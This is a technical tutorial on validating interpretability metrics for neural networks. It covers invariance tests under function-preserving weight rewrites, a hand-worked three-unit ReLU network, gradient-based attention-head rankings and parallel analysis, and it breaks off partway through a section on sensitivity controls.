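# How to validate an interpretability metric: invariance tests, networks with known mechanisms, and intervention checks

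## What an interpretability metric claims, and how it can be wrong

An interpretability metric assigns a number or ranking to something inside a neural network and is meant to measure a stated property. For example, one metric ranks the parts of a language model by how much its answers depend on them, and another estimates how many dimensions the model's internal vectors occupy. Such metrics are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations between a network's input and output. Engineers delete low-scoring parts to speed up a model, and researchers use tools' past scores to choose which ones to build on. Validating a metric means checking whether it measures the property its users think it measures.

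Interpretability metrics can rarely be checked against a known correct answer. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) points out that nobody knows the true list of features inside a large language model. Researchers therefore compare their tools by proxy scores, and a bad proxy can misdirect later work for some time before anyone notices.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Each step multiplies its input numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next step. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The values the steps produce, called activations, vary with the input. A hidden unit is a place in the middle of the chain that holds one activation.

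Between the weighted sums, the network applies a nonlinear function, because without one the network would collapse into a single weighted sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes when that activation changes by a tiny amount and everything else upstream stays fixed. If the gradient is 2, raising the activation by 0.001 raises the output by about 0.002. The gradient may not predict the effect of removing the activation altogether, because the rate may change over that larger change. Gradients are still popular because one backward pass through the network computes all of them.

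Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each position, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to, so its value at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Two kinds of block add to it. An attention block contains several heads, each of which carries information from some positions to others. A head's value weights select what to carry, and its slice of an output matrix writes the result into the stream. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a layer of hidden units that works on each position separately. Because the blocks' contributions are added together, it makes sense to talk about one head's contribution and to remove it.

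Single units often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. To address this, researchers train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the network they are studying. The SAE approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. Training penalises both the approximation error and the total size of the coefficients. A metric can score neurons, heads, directions, features or the connections between them, and "component" here means any of these.

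### Method, property and decision

Three things tend to run together in talk about metrics: the procedure that produces the number, the property that the number should measure, and the decision that somebody takes on the strength of it. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, supply a case in which all three are easy to see. They gave every attention head h a switch ξ_h that multiplies its output, with 1 for normal running and 0 for removal, and defined

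I_h = average over inputs x of |∂L(x)/∂ξ_h|,

where L is the model's loss, a measure of its error. By the chain rule the quantity between the bars equals the head's output multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. So much for the method. The property is the head's importance, meaning roughly how much the model's performance depends on it. The decision was to prune: they deleted heads in order of increasing I_h and could remove about 20% of the heads of an English-to-French translation model, and 40% of those of the language model BERT, without noticeable harm.

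A metric can lead to good decisions without being an accurate measurement. Michel and colleagues also set heads to zero one at a time. In the translation model's encoder, only 8 of 96 heads made a statistically significant difference, and removing half of those 8 *improved* the translations. I_h does not distinguish helpful heads from harmful ones because it takes an absolute value. Yet pruning by I_h worked better than pruning by the individually measured drops. This makes I_h the better guide for removing many heads together, but it does not show how well I_h measures what a single head does.

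Different scores for the same components don't have to agree. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) scores every attention head in 17 models on its alignment with human brain data, its representation of concepts, and its average effect on the correct answer under activation patching (replacing a component's activation on one input with its activation on another). Within a model, heads with higher brain scores did not have larger patching effects. The correlation between brain score and concept score averaged 0.10 and ranged from -0.20 to 0.33. This disagreement doesn't make any of the scores wrong, but it would be a mistake to treat a high brain score as a sign that the head computes the answer.

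Psychologists have long faced this problem with traits such as personality, which nobody can check directly. They call the issue construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that grade text, adds a point from measurement theory, that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores and not to the instrument by itself. On this view, one can validate I_h only as a measure of something specific, on specific inputs.

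### Writing the claim down

Before testing a metric, researchers need to write a claim about it that is precise enough to be false. The claim should specify which component the metric scores, which property it measures, and on which inputs. It should also specify which function-preserving rewrites (changes to the weights that leave the output the same on every input) should not change the score, and which result of which intervention the score should predict.

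*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that any paper making a causal claim should also list the assumptions under which its evidence supports that claim, stress-test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion changes if they fail. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu audited had a section devoted to this. They picked those papers by hand, so the count can't be generalized to the field, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

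A metric can also measure a different component from the one it names. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) compares two pieces of code that both "zero out head h" in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. GPT-2 concatenates the outputs of a layer's heads and multiplies the result by an output matrix, which mixes them. One version zeroed the head's slice before the mixing, which removed that head. The other, which Huang found in an existing implementation, zeroed a slice of the same width after the mixing, where each channel can contain output from every head in the layer. On a task of completing a repeated four-word sequence, the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

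The choice of output measure also changes which property the metric measures. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying problems right and 0.0% of a set of additions. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, and when it is near 100%, removing a head may lower the model's confidence without changing any answers. The log-probability of the correct answer changes in both cases. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise defines a head's importance as the expected rise in a log-probability loss when the head is masked, but estimates the masked loss by its median because a few examples produce very large spikes. Using the median is sensible for a stable ranking, but a head that only a small minority of inputs depend on, however heavily, can then score close to zero.

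Michel and colleagues warned that their results held for particular, rather small test sets. They repeated the ablations on data from another domain and found a correlation above 0.5 between a head's effects on the two sets. This shows that importance carries over in part, but a claim about a head's importance still needs to specify the inputs used to measure it.

The "dimension" of a representation can refer to several different properties. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of dimensions needed to represent a set of vectors accurately. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the angle alone fixes each point. Principal component analysis gives 2, because it counts the straight directions along which the points spread. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving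 Reparameterizations* (2026) distinguishes manifold dimension, covariance rank, effective rank and factor count, which need not agree, and treats whether each stays the same under a change of coordinates as a separate question.

Even when the property is well chosen, the method may not measure it accurately. TwoNN, a popular estimator of intrinsic dimension, uses the distances r1 and r2 from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a space of dimension d, the ratio μ = r2/r1 has a density of roughly d·μ^(-d-1), so the ratios cluster closer to 1 as the dimension rises, and a line fitted to their distribution gives d. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports testing TwoNN on spheres of known dimension from 1 to 8, with 500 slightly noisy points in a 32-dimensional space. The estimates were too high by factors of roughly 2 to 18, and a sphere of dimension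 1 was estimated at 18.7. The study therefore drew no conclusions from any of its dimension estimates. Noise at short range is a known weakness of TwoNN, according to *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026), while for the maximum-likelihood estimator the user sets the scale by choosing the number of neighbours k. The scale sometimes makes little difference. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter* reports no significant change for values of k from 5 to 1,000. A claim about dimension should therefore state the estimator, the sample size and the scale.

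Filled in, with the simpler linear notion of dimension, the two claims might look like this:

| Entry | Head importance | Dimension of a representation |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Each head of GPT-2 small, meaning its slice of the input to the output matrix | The activation vector of one named layer at the last token |
| Property | Average size of the change in the correct word's log-probability when the slice becomes zero | Smallest number k of straight directions that hold 99% of the variance |
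| Inputs | Held-out copying sequences | 5,000 sentences from a named corpus |
| Rewrites that should leave the score fixed | Doubling a head's value weights and halving its slice of the output matrix | Rotating the layer's coordinates and undoing the rotation in the weights that read them |
| Intervention result to predict | Heads with higher scores cause larger changes when zeroed one at a time | Flattening the vectors onto the k directions hardly changes the output |

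The last entry for dimension may well be false. A direction with little variance can still strongly affect later layers, in which case k describes how the vectors spread but is a poor guide to what the network uses. Stretching one coordinate and shrinking the weights applied to it would also change k without changing the output. A claim that k describes the network's function would have to include that k stays the same under this rescaling, and that part would be false.

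### What each test can rule out

An invariance test checks whether a metric's score stays the same when the network is rewritten without changing its output on any input. If the score changes, it depends partly on how the network is written down. A pass rules out this fault only for the rewrites tested, and it rules out no other fault, since a rule that gives every component the score 7 passes all such tests. Chen and colleagues prove that graders can likewise be invariant without being sensitive. They measure invariance as the share of irrelevant edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity as the share of relevant edits that change it. A grader with a constant verdict scores 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity. Every other pair of values is also possible, so high invariance does not guarantee any minimum sensitivity. The proof assumes only a score and two families of changes,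 so it also applies to interpretability metrics. In their tests, all seven graders were compared at an invariance of about 0.945, and they changed their verdicts on only 32% of the edits that should have changed them.

Sensitivity tests catch a metric that always returns the same score. They change the mechanism, or use a control in which the property is present or absent by construction, and check that the score responds. But a metric that reacts to any change would also pass. Repeatability doesn't establish validity either. Chanin observes that an arbitrary function of an SAE's features can be perfectly repeatable. For spurious correlation removal, a benchmark score for SAEs, five reruns on the same SAE at one setting gave a standard deviation of about 6% of the mean. On synthetic data, where the true features are known, the score at that setting had a rank correlation of -0.64 with the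 SAEs' actual quality, and more reruns would not have corrected the sign.

That second finding required a known-mechanism network, or a similar system whose makers know what it contains, so that they could check whether the metric was right. Only this kind of test can show directly that a score picks out the wrong component. However, its results may not hold for networks whose mechanisms are unknown. In Chanin's trials, the correlation between the same benchmark score, at its standard setting, and true quality ranged from 0.90 to -0.10 across reasonable variants of the synthetic model.

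Intervention checks avoid that step because they run on the network of interest itself. They compare the change the score predicts with the change that occurs when a researcher alters the component, and they can expose a score that has no bearing on the output. They cannot by themselves establish what the component does. Zeroing Huang's top five heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412 on fresh examples, against 0.029 for randomly drawn heads, so the effect was real. But it was doubtful whether the effect was specific to copying, because the heads' extra effect on copying over arithmetic was not clearly larger than that of random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun). Lin and Liu write that "Validation is not identification", meaning that seeing the output change does not explain why the change singles out one mechanism.

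Barez and colleagues use a different set of dimensions (faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to human readers) and also hold that no single one is enough.

### A three-unit network

A network small enough to work by hand will serve as the running example. It has three inputs and three hidden units,

h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(x2), h3 = ReLU(x3),

and one output,

y = 1 - ReLU(1 - h1 - h2 - 0·h3).

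The units enter the inner sum with outgoing weights -1, -1 and 0. Unit 3 is active whenever x3 is positive, but its zero weight keeps it from affecting the output. When h1 + h2 is at most 1, the inner ReLU passes its argument through and y = h1 + h2. When h1 + h2 is above 1, the argument is negative, so the ReLU returns 0 and y stays at 1. This levelling-off is called saturation. For example, inputs (0.25, 0.5, 2) give an output of 0.75, while inputs (0.75, 0.5, 2) give a sum of 1.25 and an output of 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates saturation with a two-input version of this network. The version here adds the separate hidden layer and the third unit.

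Three scores compete as measures of a unit's importance to y:

- W_i, the size of the unit's outgoing weight, ignoring its sign.
- G_i = h_i × ∂y/∂h_i, the unit's activation times the gradient of the output with respect to it. Where ReLU has its corner, at an argument of exactly 0, the gradient counts as 0.
- A_i, the drop in y when h_i becomes zero and the other two units keep their values.

W_i depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input, whereas G_i and A_i depend on the input. G_i is the formula of Michel and colleagues applied to a unit instead of a head and to y instead of the loss, without the absolute value or the average. Shrikumar and colleagues note that multiplying a gradient by an input gives a linear estimate of how much the output changes as that input goes from zero to its current value. By the same reasoning, G_i estimates A_i without zeroing the unit,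 and attribution patching extends the idea to swapping activations between inputs.

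## Testing invariance: rewriting a network without changing its output

A network can compute the same function with infinitely many settings of its weights, and an invariance test compares a score across a few of them. Pal and Rai (2026) define two ways to pass such a test in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*. A score φ is invariant under a set of rewrites if φ(T(w)) = φ(w) for every rewrite T in the set and all weights w. It is equivariant if φ(T(w)) follows from φ(w) by a known rule. Scores of single components usually need the second definition, because when two hidden units swap places, their scores should swap too.

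Engineers already rewrite networks this way for practical reasons, such as compression. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) gives examples. Some quantisation methods, which store numbers at lower precision, first even out the weight ranges of neighbouring layers, and one pruning method rotates the network's internal vectors before deleting rows and columns. A metric applied afterwards is computed from weights whose scale or direction engineers chose for efficiency.

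### Rewriting hidden units

The simplest rewrite is to reorder the units in a layer, keeping each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it. The next layer then adds up the same contributions in a different order. This only requires that all the units apply the same nonlinear function.

The second rewrite uses a property of ReLU. For any c > 0,

ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z),

because both sides equal c·z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. So multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, leaves the output unchanged. The factor has to be positive, since ReLU(-2) is 0 and not -ReLU(2). The function also has to be free of any built-in scale, which rules out smooth curves such as the sigmoid. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, list purely linear layers and leaky rectifiers (ReLUs that let a small share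 of negative values through) among the other cases that qualify.

Many recent language models use a gated unit called SwiGLU, which multiplies a smooth gate signal by a second weighted sum. The second sum is linear, so multiplying its weights by a nonzero constant c and dividing the unit's outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. The gate's weights must stay the same, because scaling the gate's input by c does not scale its output by c.

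### Rewriting attention heads

An attention head computes how strongly one position attends to another by taking the dot product of a query vector, x·W_Q, and a key vector, x'·W_K. The result depends on the weights only through the product W_Q·W_K^T. Multiplying W_Q by c and dividing W_K by c therefore doesn't change the result, provided that any biases are scaled with their weights. More generally, replacing W_Q with W_Q·G and W_K with W_K·G^(-T) preserves W_Q·W_K^T for any invertible matrix G.

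The value and output weights form another such pair. The head averages the vectors x·W_V over positions and multiplies the result by W_O, so its output depends on these weights only through the product W_V·W_O. Scaling the two weights by c and 1/c, or replacing them with W_V·G and G^(-1)·W_O, leaves the output unchanged.

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) restricts the query-key rewrite. It encodes word order by rotating each query and key, two coordinates at a time, through angles proportional to the token's position. This places a rotation R, which depends on the distance between the two tokens, between the query and key weights, so the rewritten product is W_Q·G·R·G^(-1)·W_K^T. For the output to stay the same, G must commute with R at every distance. Scaling by a number and rotating within one of RoPE's coordinate pairs both commute with R, but a G that mixes pairs that rotate at different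 rates does not. The value-output rewrite is unaffected because RoPE doesn't rotate the values. In some models, several query heads share one key head to save memory, so those query heads must also share the same scaling factor c.

### Rotating the residual stream

Each block reads from and writes to the residual stream through weight matrices, so one can also change the stream's coordinates. Let R be an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, with or without a reflection), so that R·R^T is the identity. Every matrix that writes to the stream, including the token embedding table, is multiplied by R on the right, and every matrix that reads from it is multiplied by R^T on the left. The stream then holds x·R instead of x, and each read still gives x·R·R^T·W = x·W.

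Normalisation complicates this because most transformers rescale the stream's vector before each read. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. A rotation preserves the vector's size, so it doesn't affect the division, but it mixes coordinates that have different gains. Absorbing the gains into the next weight matrix first solves this problem, and any rotation R is then allowed.

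LayerNorm also subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, which removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, ..., 1). The rotation therefore has to leave that direction fixed. For example, LayerNorm turns (1, 1) into zero, but a 45-degree rotation takes (1, 1) to (1.41, 0), which LayerNorm does not turn into zero. Karasan, in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, uses all orthogonal matrices for models with RMSNorm, and only those that leave the all-ones vector fixed (R·1 = 1) for a model with LayerNorm.

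### Changing the basis between low-rank factors

LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains few parameters, adds a product B·A to a weight matrix, where B has r columns, A has r rows, and r is small. For any invertible r×r matrix G, replacing B with B·G and A with G^(-1)·A leaves the product unchanged. The network's output is then also unchanged, provided there is no nonlinearity or normalisation between the two factors.

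This rewrite can change what a component is. Unit 5 is still recognisable when only scales or positions change, but G can mix the r coordinates so that coordinate 1 becomes a different object. If r = 2 and B and A are both the identity, deleting coordinate 1 removes a matrix whose only nonzero entry is 1. After a rewrite in which G has rows (1, 10) and (0, 1), the product B·A is still the identity, but deleting coordinate 1 removes the row (1, -10), whose length is about 10. Kim proves that the size of such a deletion can take any value from the product's smallest nonzero singular value upwards. Even a direct ablation is therefore ambiguous, because what it removes depends on the rewrite.

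### The audit procedure

The test begins with the written claim about the metric, which lists the rewrites that should not matter. The tester applies one of them to a copy of the network and runs both versions on the same inputs. The largest logit difference,

δ = max over inputs x and outputs j of |z_j(x) - z'_j(x)|,

compares their raw output scores, or logits, before the conversion to probabilities. In exact arithmetic δ would be 0, and in practice it should be no larger than rounding error. Kim's reference code stops with an error if δ exceeds 0.01 or if more than 0.1% of the predictions change. Karasan required the same generated tokens and errors below 0.0001 in the log-probabilities. If the networks fail this check, the test is void, since a change in score could then reflect a change in the function.

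Next come the scores themselves, s for the original and s' for the rewritten network. Reordered components go back to their old positions before the comparison. Anything that the metric fitted to the old activations, such as an SAE, must undergo the matching change of coordinates; otherwise the test merely finds that a tool built for one coordinate system fails in another. Three numbers then describe how far the scores have moved:

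- The Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation between the ranks in s and the ranks in s'. It equals 1 when the order is the same.
- The top-k overlap is |Top_k(s) ∩ Top_k(s')| / k, the share of the k highest-scoring components that stay in the top k.
- The decision change is a distance between what a user would do with s and with s'. It may be the share of yes-or-no verdicts that flip, or the gap in accuracy between two networks pruned by the two rankings.

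The decision rule should stay fixed in between. A threshold tuned afresh on the rewritten network could hide a shift in the scores.

If a metric involves random sampling, the tester should also run it on the unaltered network with a new random seed. Only differences well beyond those caused by reseeding are evidence against the metric. The scaling factors should differ between components, because multiplying every unit by the same factor can change all the scores without changing their order. The tester should also try both weak and strong rescaling. In Kim's 324 tests on DistilBERT, a small text model, the top three heads by gradient size had a mean overlap of 0.787 under mild rescaling and 0.512 under aggressive rescaling.

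### Two examples by hand

In the three-unit network, multiply the incoming weight of unit 1 by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

h1 = ReLU(10·x1), y = 1 - ReLU(1 - 0.1·h1 - h2 - 0·h3).

On the input (0.25, 0.5, 2), the two versions compare as follows.

| Quantity | Original | Unit 1 scaled by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Output y | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Activations h | (0.25, 0.5, 2) | (2.5, 0.5, 2) |
| Gradients ∂y/∂h | (1, 1, 0) | (0.1, 1, 0) |
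| Outgoing-weight score W | (1, 1, 0) | (0.1, 1, 0) |
| Gradient score G | (0.25, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.5, 0) |
| Ablation score A | (0.25, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.5, 0) |

W fails. Scaling unit 1 by 0.1 would have given it a score of 10, so whether it ranks above or below unit 2 depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Rescaling preserves only whether a weight is zero, so W can identify unit 3 as disconnected but can't compare units 1 and 2. G passes because the activation is multiplied by the same factor that the gradient is divided by, which leaves their product unchanged. The head score of Michel and colleagues passes for the same reason when the value and output weights are rescaled. A passes because zeroing the unit removes the same contribution from the sum in both versions of the network.

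The second example concerns a different gradient score, the overall size of the gradients with respect to a head's query and key weights. If w' = c·w, then moving w' by a small ε moves w by only ε/c, so the gradient with respect to w' is 1/c times the old one. Multiplying the query weights by c and dividing the key weights by c therefore shrinks the query gradient and enlarges the key gradient. Write a for the squared length of the original key gradient and b for that of the query gradient. The combined score satisfies

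S(c)^2 = a·c^2 + b/c^2.

With a = b = 1, the score is √2 ≈ 1.41 at c = 1 and √(9 + 1/9) ≈ 3.02 at c = 3. A second head whose score stays at 2 therefore ranks above the first head before the rewrite and below it afterward, even though the network's output hasn't changed.

Each head's S has a minimum, √(2√(ab)), but no maximum. Scaling can therefore raise every head's S above the largest of these minima and put the heads in any order. Kim proves that this can produce any ranking if the heads can be scaled independently and none of their gradients is zero. On one layer of DistilBERT, Kim reversed the order of all 12 heads using factors between 0.159 and 4.53. No logit changed by more than 0.00001, and no prediction changed.

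### Sharpness, an earlier case

A well-known precedent comes from the debate about why trained networks do well on new data. One long-standing hypothesis is that they do so when training ends in a flat minimum, where the loss hardly rises as the weights move, rather than a sharp one, where it rises steeply. A common measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most.

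The smallest example has two weights, the function w2·ReLU(w1·x), and the loss (w1·w2 - 1)^2 from a single data point at x = 1 with target 1. The loss is zero at any positive weights with w1·w2 = 1, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian there is 2(w1^2 + w2^2). This eigenvalue is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although both settings compute the same function and so do equally well on new data. More generally, Dinh and colleagues prove that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has equivalent minima whose largest curvature is arbitrarily large.

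They also examined a measure that fails in the opposite way. It defines flatness as the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. Because rescaling can extend this region indefinitely, its volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero. The measure is therefore invariant to rescaling but cannot distinguish these minima. Some measures of similarity between networks also ignore too many differences.

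*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) addresses the first problem by multiplying the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the two-weight example, the curvature along w1 is 2·w2^2. Multiplying this by w1^2 gives 2·(w1·w2)^2, which is 2 at every minimum.

The original hypothesis survived in a weaker form. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) notes that later studies kept finding a link between flatness and good performance on new data, and finds in synthetic tasks that both sharp and flat models can generalise perfectly. These results are compatible with the theorem of Dinh and colleagues, because a quantity that depends on the coordinates can still correlate with performance among networks that ordinary training produces, even though it can't be the reason a given function generalises.

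### Gradient rankings of attention heads

Kim ran the audit on trained transformers to find out how much the problem matters outside constructed examples. The main set has 66 tests, each on one attention layer of a text classifier, with the raw gradient size of each head as the score. The three highest-scoring heads before and after rescaling had a median overlap of 1/3. This is no better than chance, since each layer has 12 heads and two random sets of three would have the same median overlap. A score based on removing each head and measuring the change in output had an overlap of 1 in all 66 tests.

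The consequences for pruning varied widely. In the most extreme of 14 network-wide tests, Kim used ELECTRA, a language model trained here to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Kim ranked all the heads in the original and rescaled versions and deleted the 22 with the smallest gradients from each. The two versions made identical predictions before pruning, and only four heads differed between the lists. After pruning, the original classified 50.92% of the reviews correctly, which is close to guessing, while the rescaled version classified 94.84% correctly, close to the full network's 95.18%. A ranking computed from a network's published weights is therefore not necessarily trustworthy.

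Kim chose the rescaling factors, so the tests show what can happen to a network that someone has rescaled, not what usually happens to a downloaded one. The imbalances Kim found in eight public models were milder, and factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to even out their paired weights. Mild rescaling still produced a gap of 17.89 percentage points on a paraphrase task. On the film reviews, it changed the lists of unimportant heads but moved accuracy by less than one point. The audit compares rankings as well as final performance because two lists can name different heads, yet removing either set can do equally little harm.

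### Counting components against shuffled data

A dimension estimate can also fail because of the baseline it uses for comparison, which is harder to see. Karasan tested parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many directions in a set of vectors carry real structure. The method starts with a table of activation vectors, with one row per token and one column per coordinate. It computes the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which give the variance along each of the data's main directions. It then repeatedly shuffles each column separately, which keeps each coordinate's values but destroys the correlations between coordinates, and recomputes the eigenvalues after each shuffle. Starting from the largest original eigenvalue, it counts directions as real until it reaches one whose eigenvalue doesn't exceed those from nearly all of the shuffles.

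Rotating the vectors doesn't change the observed eigenvalues, but it does change the shuffled ones. Shuffling preserves each column's variance and, on average, removes the covariances, so the expected baseline is the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which depends on the axes. Suppose that all the points lie on a line with variance 4. If the line runs along the first axis, the second column contains only zeros, so there is no correlation for shuffling to remove. The baseline is 4, the observed eigenvalue of 4 does not exceed it, and the count is 0. If the line is rotated by 45 degrees, each column has a variance of 2. After shuffling a table with many rows, the largest eigenvalue is close to 2, so the observed 4 exceeds it and the count is 1.

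Karasan tested five language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on three sets of question-answering documents, with five rotations per model, for 75 comparisons in total. The method chose a number of components for each document excerpt, then used a score built on those components to classify whether the excerpt contained the evidence for an answer. In the median comparison, the number of components changed for 79% of the excerpts and the classification changed for 26%. The number of components usually changed by only 2, from a typical value of 39, so small changes were enough to alter what a user would conclude.

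Two controls narrow down the cause. The first omitted the step that divides each column by its standard deviation, because that step also depends on the axes and could have changed the observed eigenvalues. Without it, those eigenvalues stayed fixed and only the baseline could change, yet 1,141 of 1,200 counts changed. The second control repeated the full method on the unrotated activations with new random shuffles, which changed 74 of 1,200 counts and none of the verdicts. With one rerun per setting on four of the five models, it gives only a rough estimate of the random variation, but the difference from the rotated runs is large.

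More careful shuffling would not fix the method. Karasan proves that no baseline made from the data alone can keep every column's values, rotate with the data under every rotation, and remove the correlations. Any direction can become a coordinate axis after a suitable rotation, so a baseline that meets the first two conditions must preserve the data's spread along every direction. That determines the whole cloud of points, including its correlations. A baseline drawn from a spherical Gaussian with the same total variance rotates with the data but does not keep each column's values. The proof requires the full set of rotations, so it covers RMSNorm models. For LayerNorm, Karasan gives only a constructed example in which the count changes.

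### Repairing a score that fails

The first remedy is to put the network into a standard form before scoring it. For a pair of weight matrices, this means choosing the scaling factor c that makes their sizes equal, so that every rescaled copy ends up with the same weights. In the rewritten three-unit network, unit 1 has an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1. Balancing returns both weights to 1, which also returns the score W_1 to 1. Unit 3 needs a separate rule because its outgoing weight is 0, and no scaling factor can make that equal to its incoming weight.

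Balancing resolves the ambiguity by convention. Pal and Rai use it to stabilise estimates of a network's uncertainty. They allow a family of standard forms, ranging from normalising the incoming weights to normalising the outgoing ones. Rescaling doesn't change the result under any given form, but results can differ between forms, and researchers have to use the data to select one. Researchers who score balanced weights should therefore report which form of balancing they used.

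A score can also combine quantities whose scales cancel, as G does. Kim multiplies the size of each block of weights by the size of its gradient, and the top three heads under this score stayed the same in all 66 tests. The scales cancel when a rewrite only rescales weights, but not when it mixes coordinates. For low-rank products, Kim derives a gradient score that no invertible change of coordinates affects. It assigns one number to the whole product rather than scoring each coordinate, which is appropriate because the coordinates have no fixed identity.

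The remaining option is to remove the component and measure how the output changes. This takes at least one extra run of the network per component, and the component must still be the same object after the rewrite.

Metrics can often be made invariant with little loss of accuracy. Karasan compared parallel analysis with two other scores, one that keeps the fewest directions holding 90% of the variance and one that gives each direction a gradually decreasing weight. Rotation changed neither of these two by more than 0.0000001. The median probability that an excerpt with the evidence scored above one without it was 0.697 for the first, 0.712 for the second and 0.703 for parallel analysis. But a score that has been made invariant can still be a poor one. After balancing, Kim got identical pruning lists in all 14 network-wide tests, yet pruning by some of those lists could still damage the network.

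### Are some bases special?

Testing a metric by rotating the residual stream assumes that the stream's axes are interchangeable, which they may not be. Nonlinear functions and popular optimisers act on one coordinate at a time, so training might give individual axes a meaning that a rotation destroys. A score that depends on the axes could then be measuring a real property of the network.

A metric for individual neurons in the hidden layer of an MLP may depend on the neuron basis, and the invariance test allows for this. Applying ReLU to a rotated vector does not generally give the same result as applying ReLU first and then rotating, so a general rotation of the hidden layer changes the network's function and is not one of the test's rewrites. The architecture determines the hidden units up to their order and positive scale.

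The residual stream is less clear-cut. No ReLU acts on it directly, but the optimiser Adam adapts its step separately for each weight, so two networks that compute the same function in different coordinates can train differently. Kim found that a rescaled network's next update had a different effect from the original's, even with a correctly converted copy of the optimiser's history. Karasan's counts are also weak evidence that trained axes differ from rotated ones. Across 7,500 rotated cases, the count was lower than the original in 5,025 and higher in 1,238, whereas interchangeable axes should have produced about as many rises as falls. Karasan, however, links the direction of the shift to the particular family of rotations used.

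Lee and Kondor (2026) argue the opposite case in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. They prove that if two models with linear output layers give the same scores on every input, an invertible linear map turns one model's final-layer vectors into the other's, provided that the vectors span the whole space and the output layers have full rank. If the output layers have biases, the map may also need a shift. They apply this to probes, which are small models trained to read a property from activations. A probe that may use only a few products of coordinates can succeed in one basis and fail in another, although both hold the same information. They argue that using a single model doesn't remove the difficulty, since its coordinates are still only one description of that information.

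The two positions answer different questions. Lee and Kondor's theorem concerns the information available at the final layer, regardless of the network's history. It doesn't rule out that training made some axes special, but that would be a fact about the trained network, not its function. Which position applies to a metric depends on which of these the metric claims to measure.

A basis-dependent score is legitimate when the claim is about the coordinates, such as a claim about rounding error under quantisation, which depends on the stored numbers, or about the effect of the next training step. A score may also serve as an empirical predictor among networks from one training recipe, as sharpness might, but the claim must then be limited to that stated recipe and cannot extend to networks rescaled after training. If the claim is that the trained axes of the residual stream are special, the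 rewrites can serve as a control. Comparing the score in the trained basis with scores in many randomly rotated ones shows whether the trained basis stands out.

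## Testing sensitivity: random networks, shuffled labels and other controls

A sensitivity test destroys the mechanism that a metric is meant to measure and checks whether the score changes, whereas an invariance test preserves the network's function. If the score doesn't change, it was measuring something else, perhaps the input data or the network's architecture.

The three-unit network can illustrate both outcomes. We add a fourth importance score, the activation h_i itself, based on the assumption that a highly active unit must matter. We then replace the outgoing weights (-1, -1, 0) with random ones, (-0.3, 0.2, -0.1), and keep the input at (0.25, 0.5, 2).

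| Score | Original weights | Random outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing-weight score W | (1, 1, 0) | (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) |
| Gradient score G | (0.25, 0.5, 0) | (0.075, -0.1, 0.2) |
| Ablation score A | (0.25, 0.5, 0) | (0.075, -0.1, 0.2) |
| Activation h | (0.25, 0.5, 2) | (0.25, 0.5, 2) |

W, G and A change. All three now give unit 3 a score above zero, which is correct because the random weights connect it to the output. The activation score stays the same and ranks unit 3 first in both networks, although unit 3 has no effect in the original. W passes this test even though it failed the rescaling test.

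### What each control excludes

A sound metric should detect the property it measures in positive controls, which are built to have it, and not in negative controls, which are built to lack it. Four negative controls are common, presented here roughly from easiest to hardest to pass.

| Control | Explanation of a high score that it can exclude |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels or concepts | The metric's fitting procedure can produce a high score from any labels |
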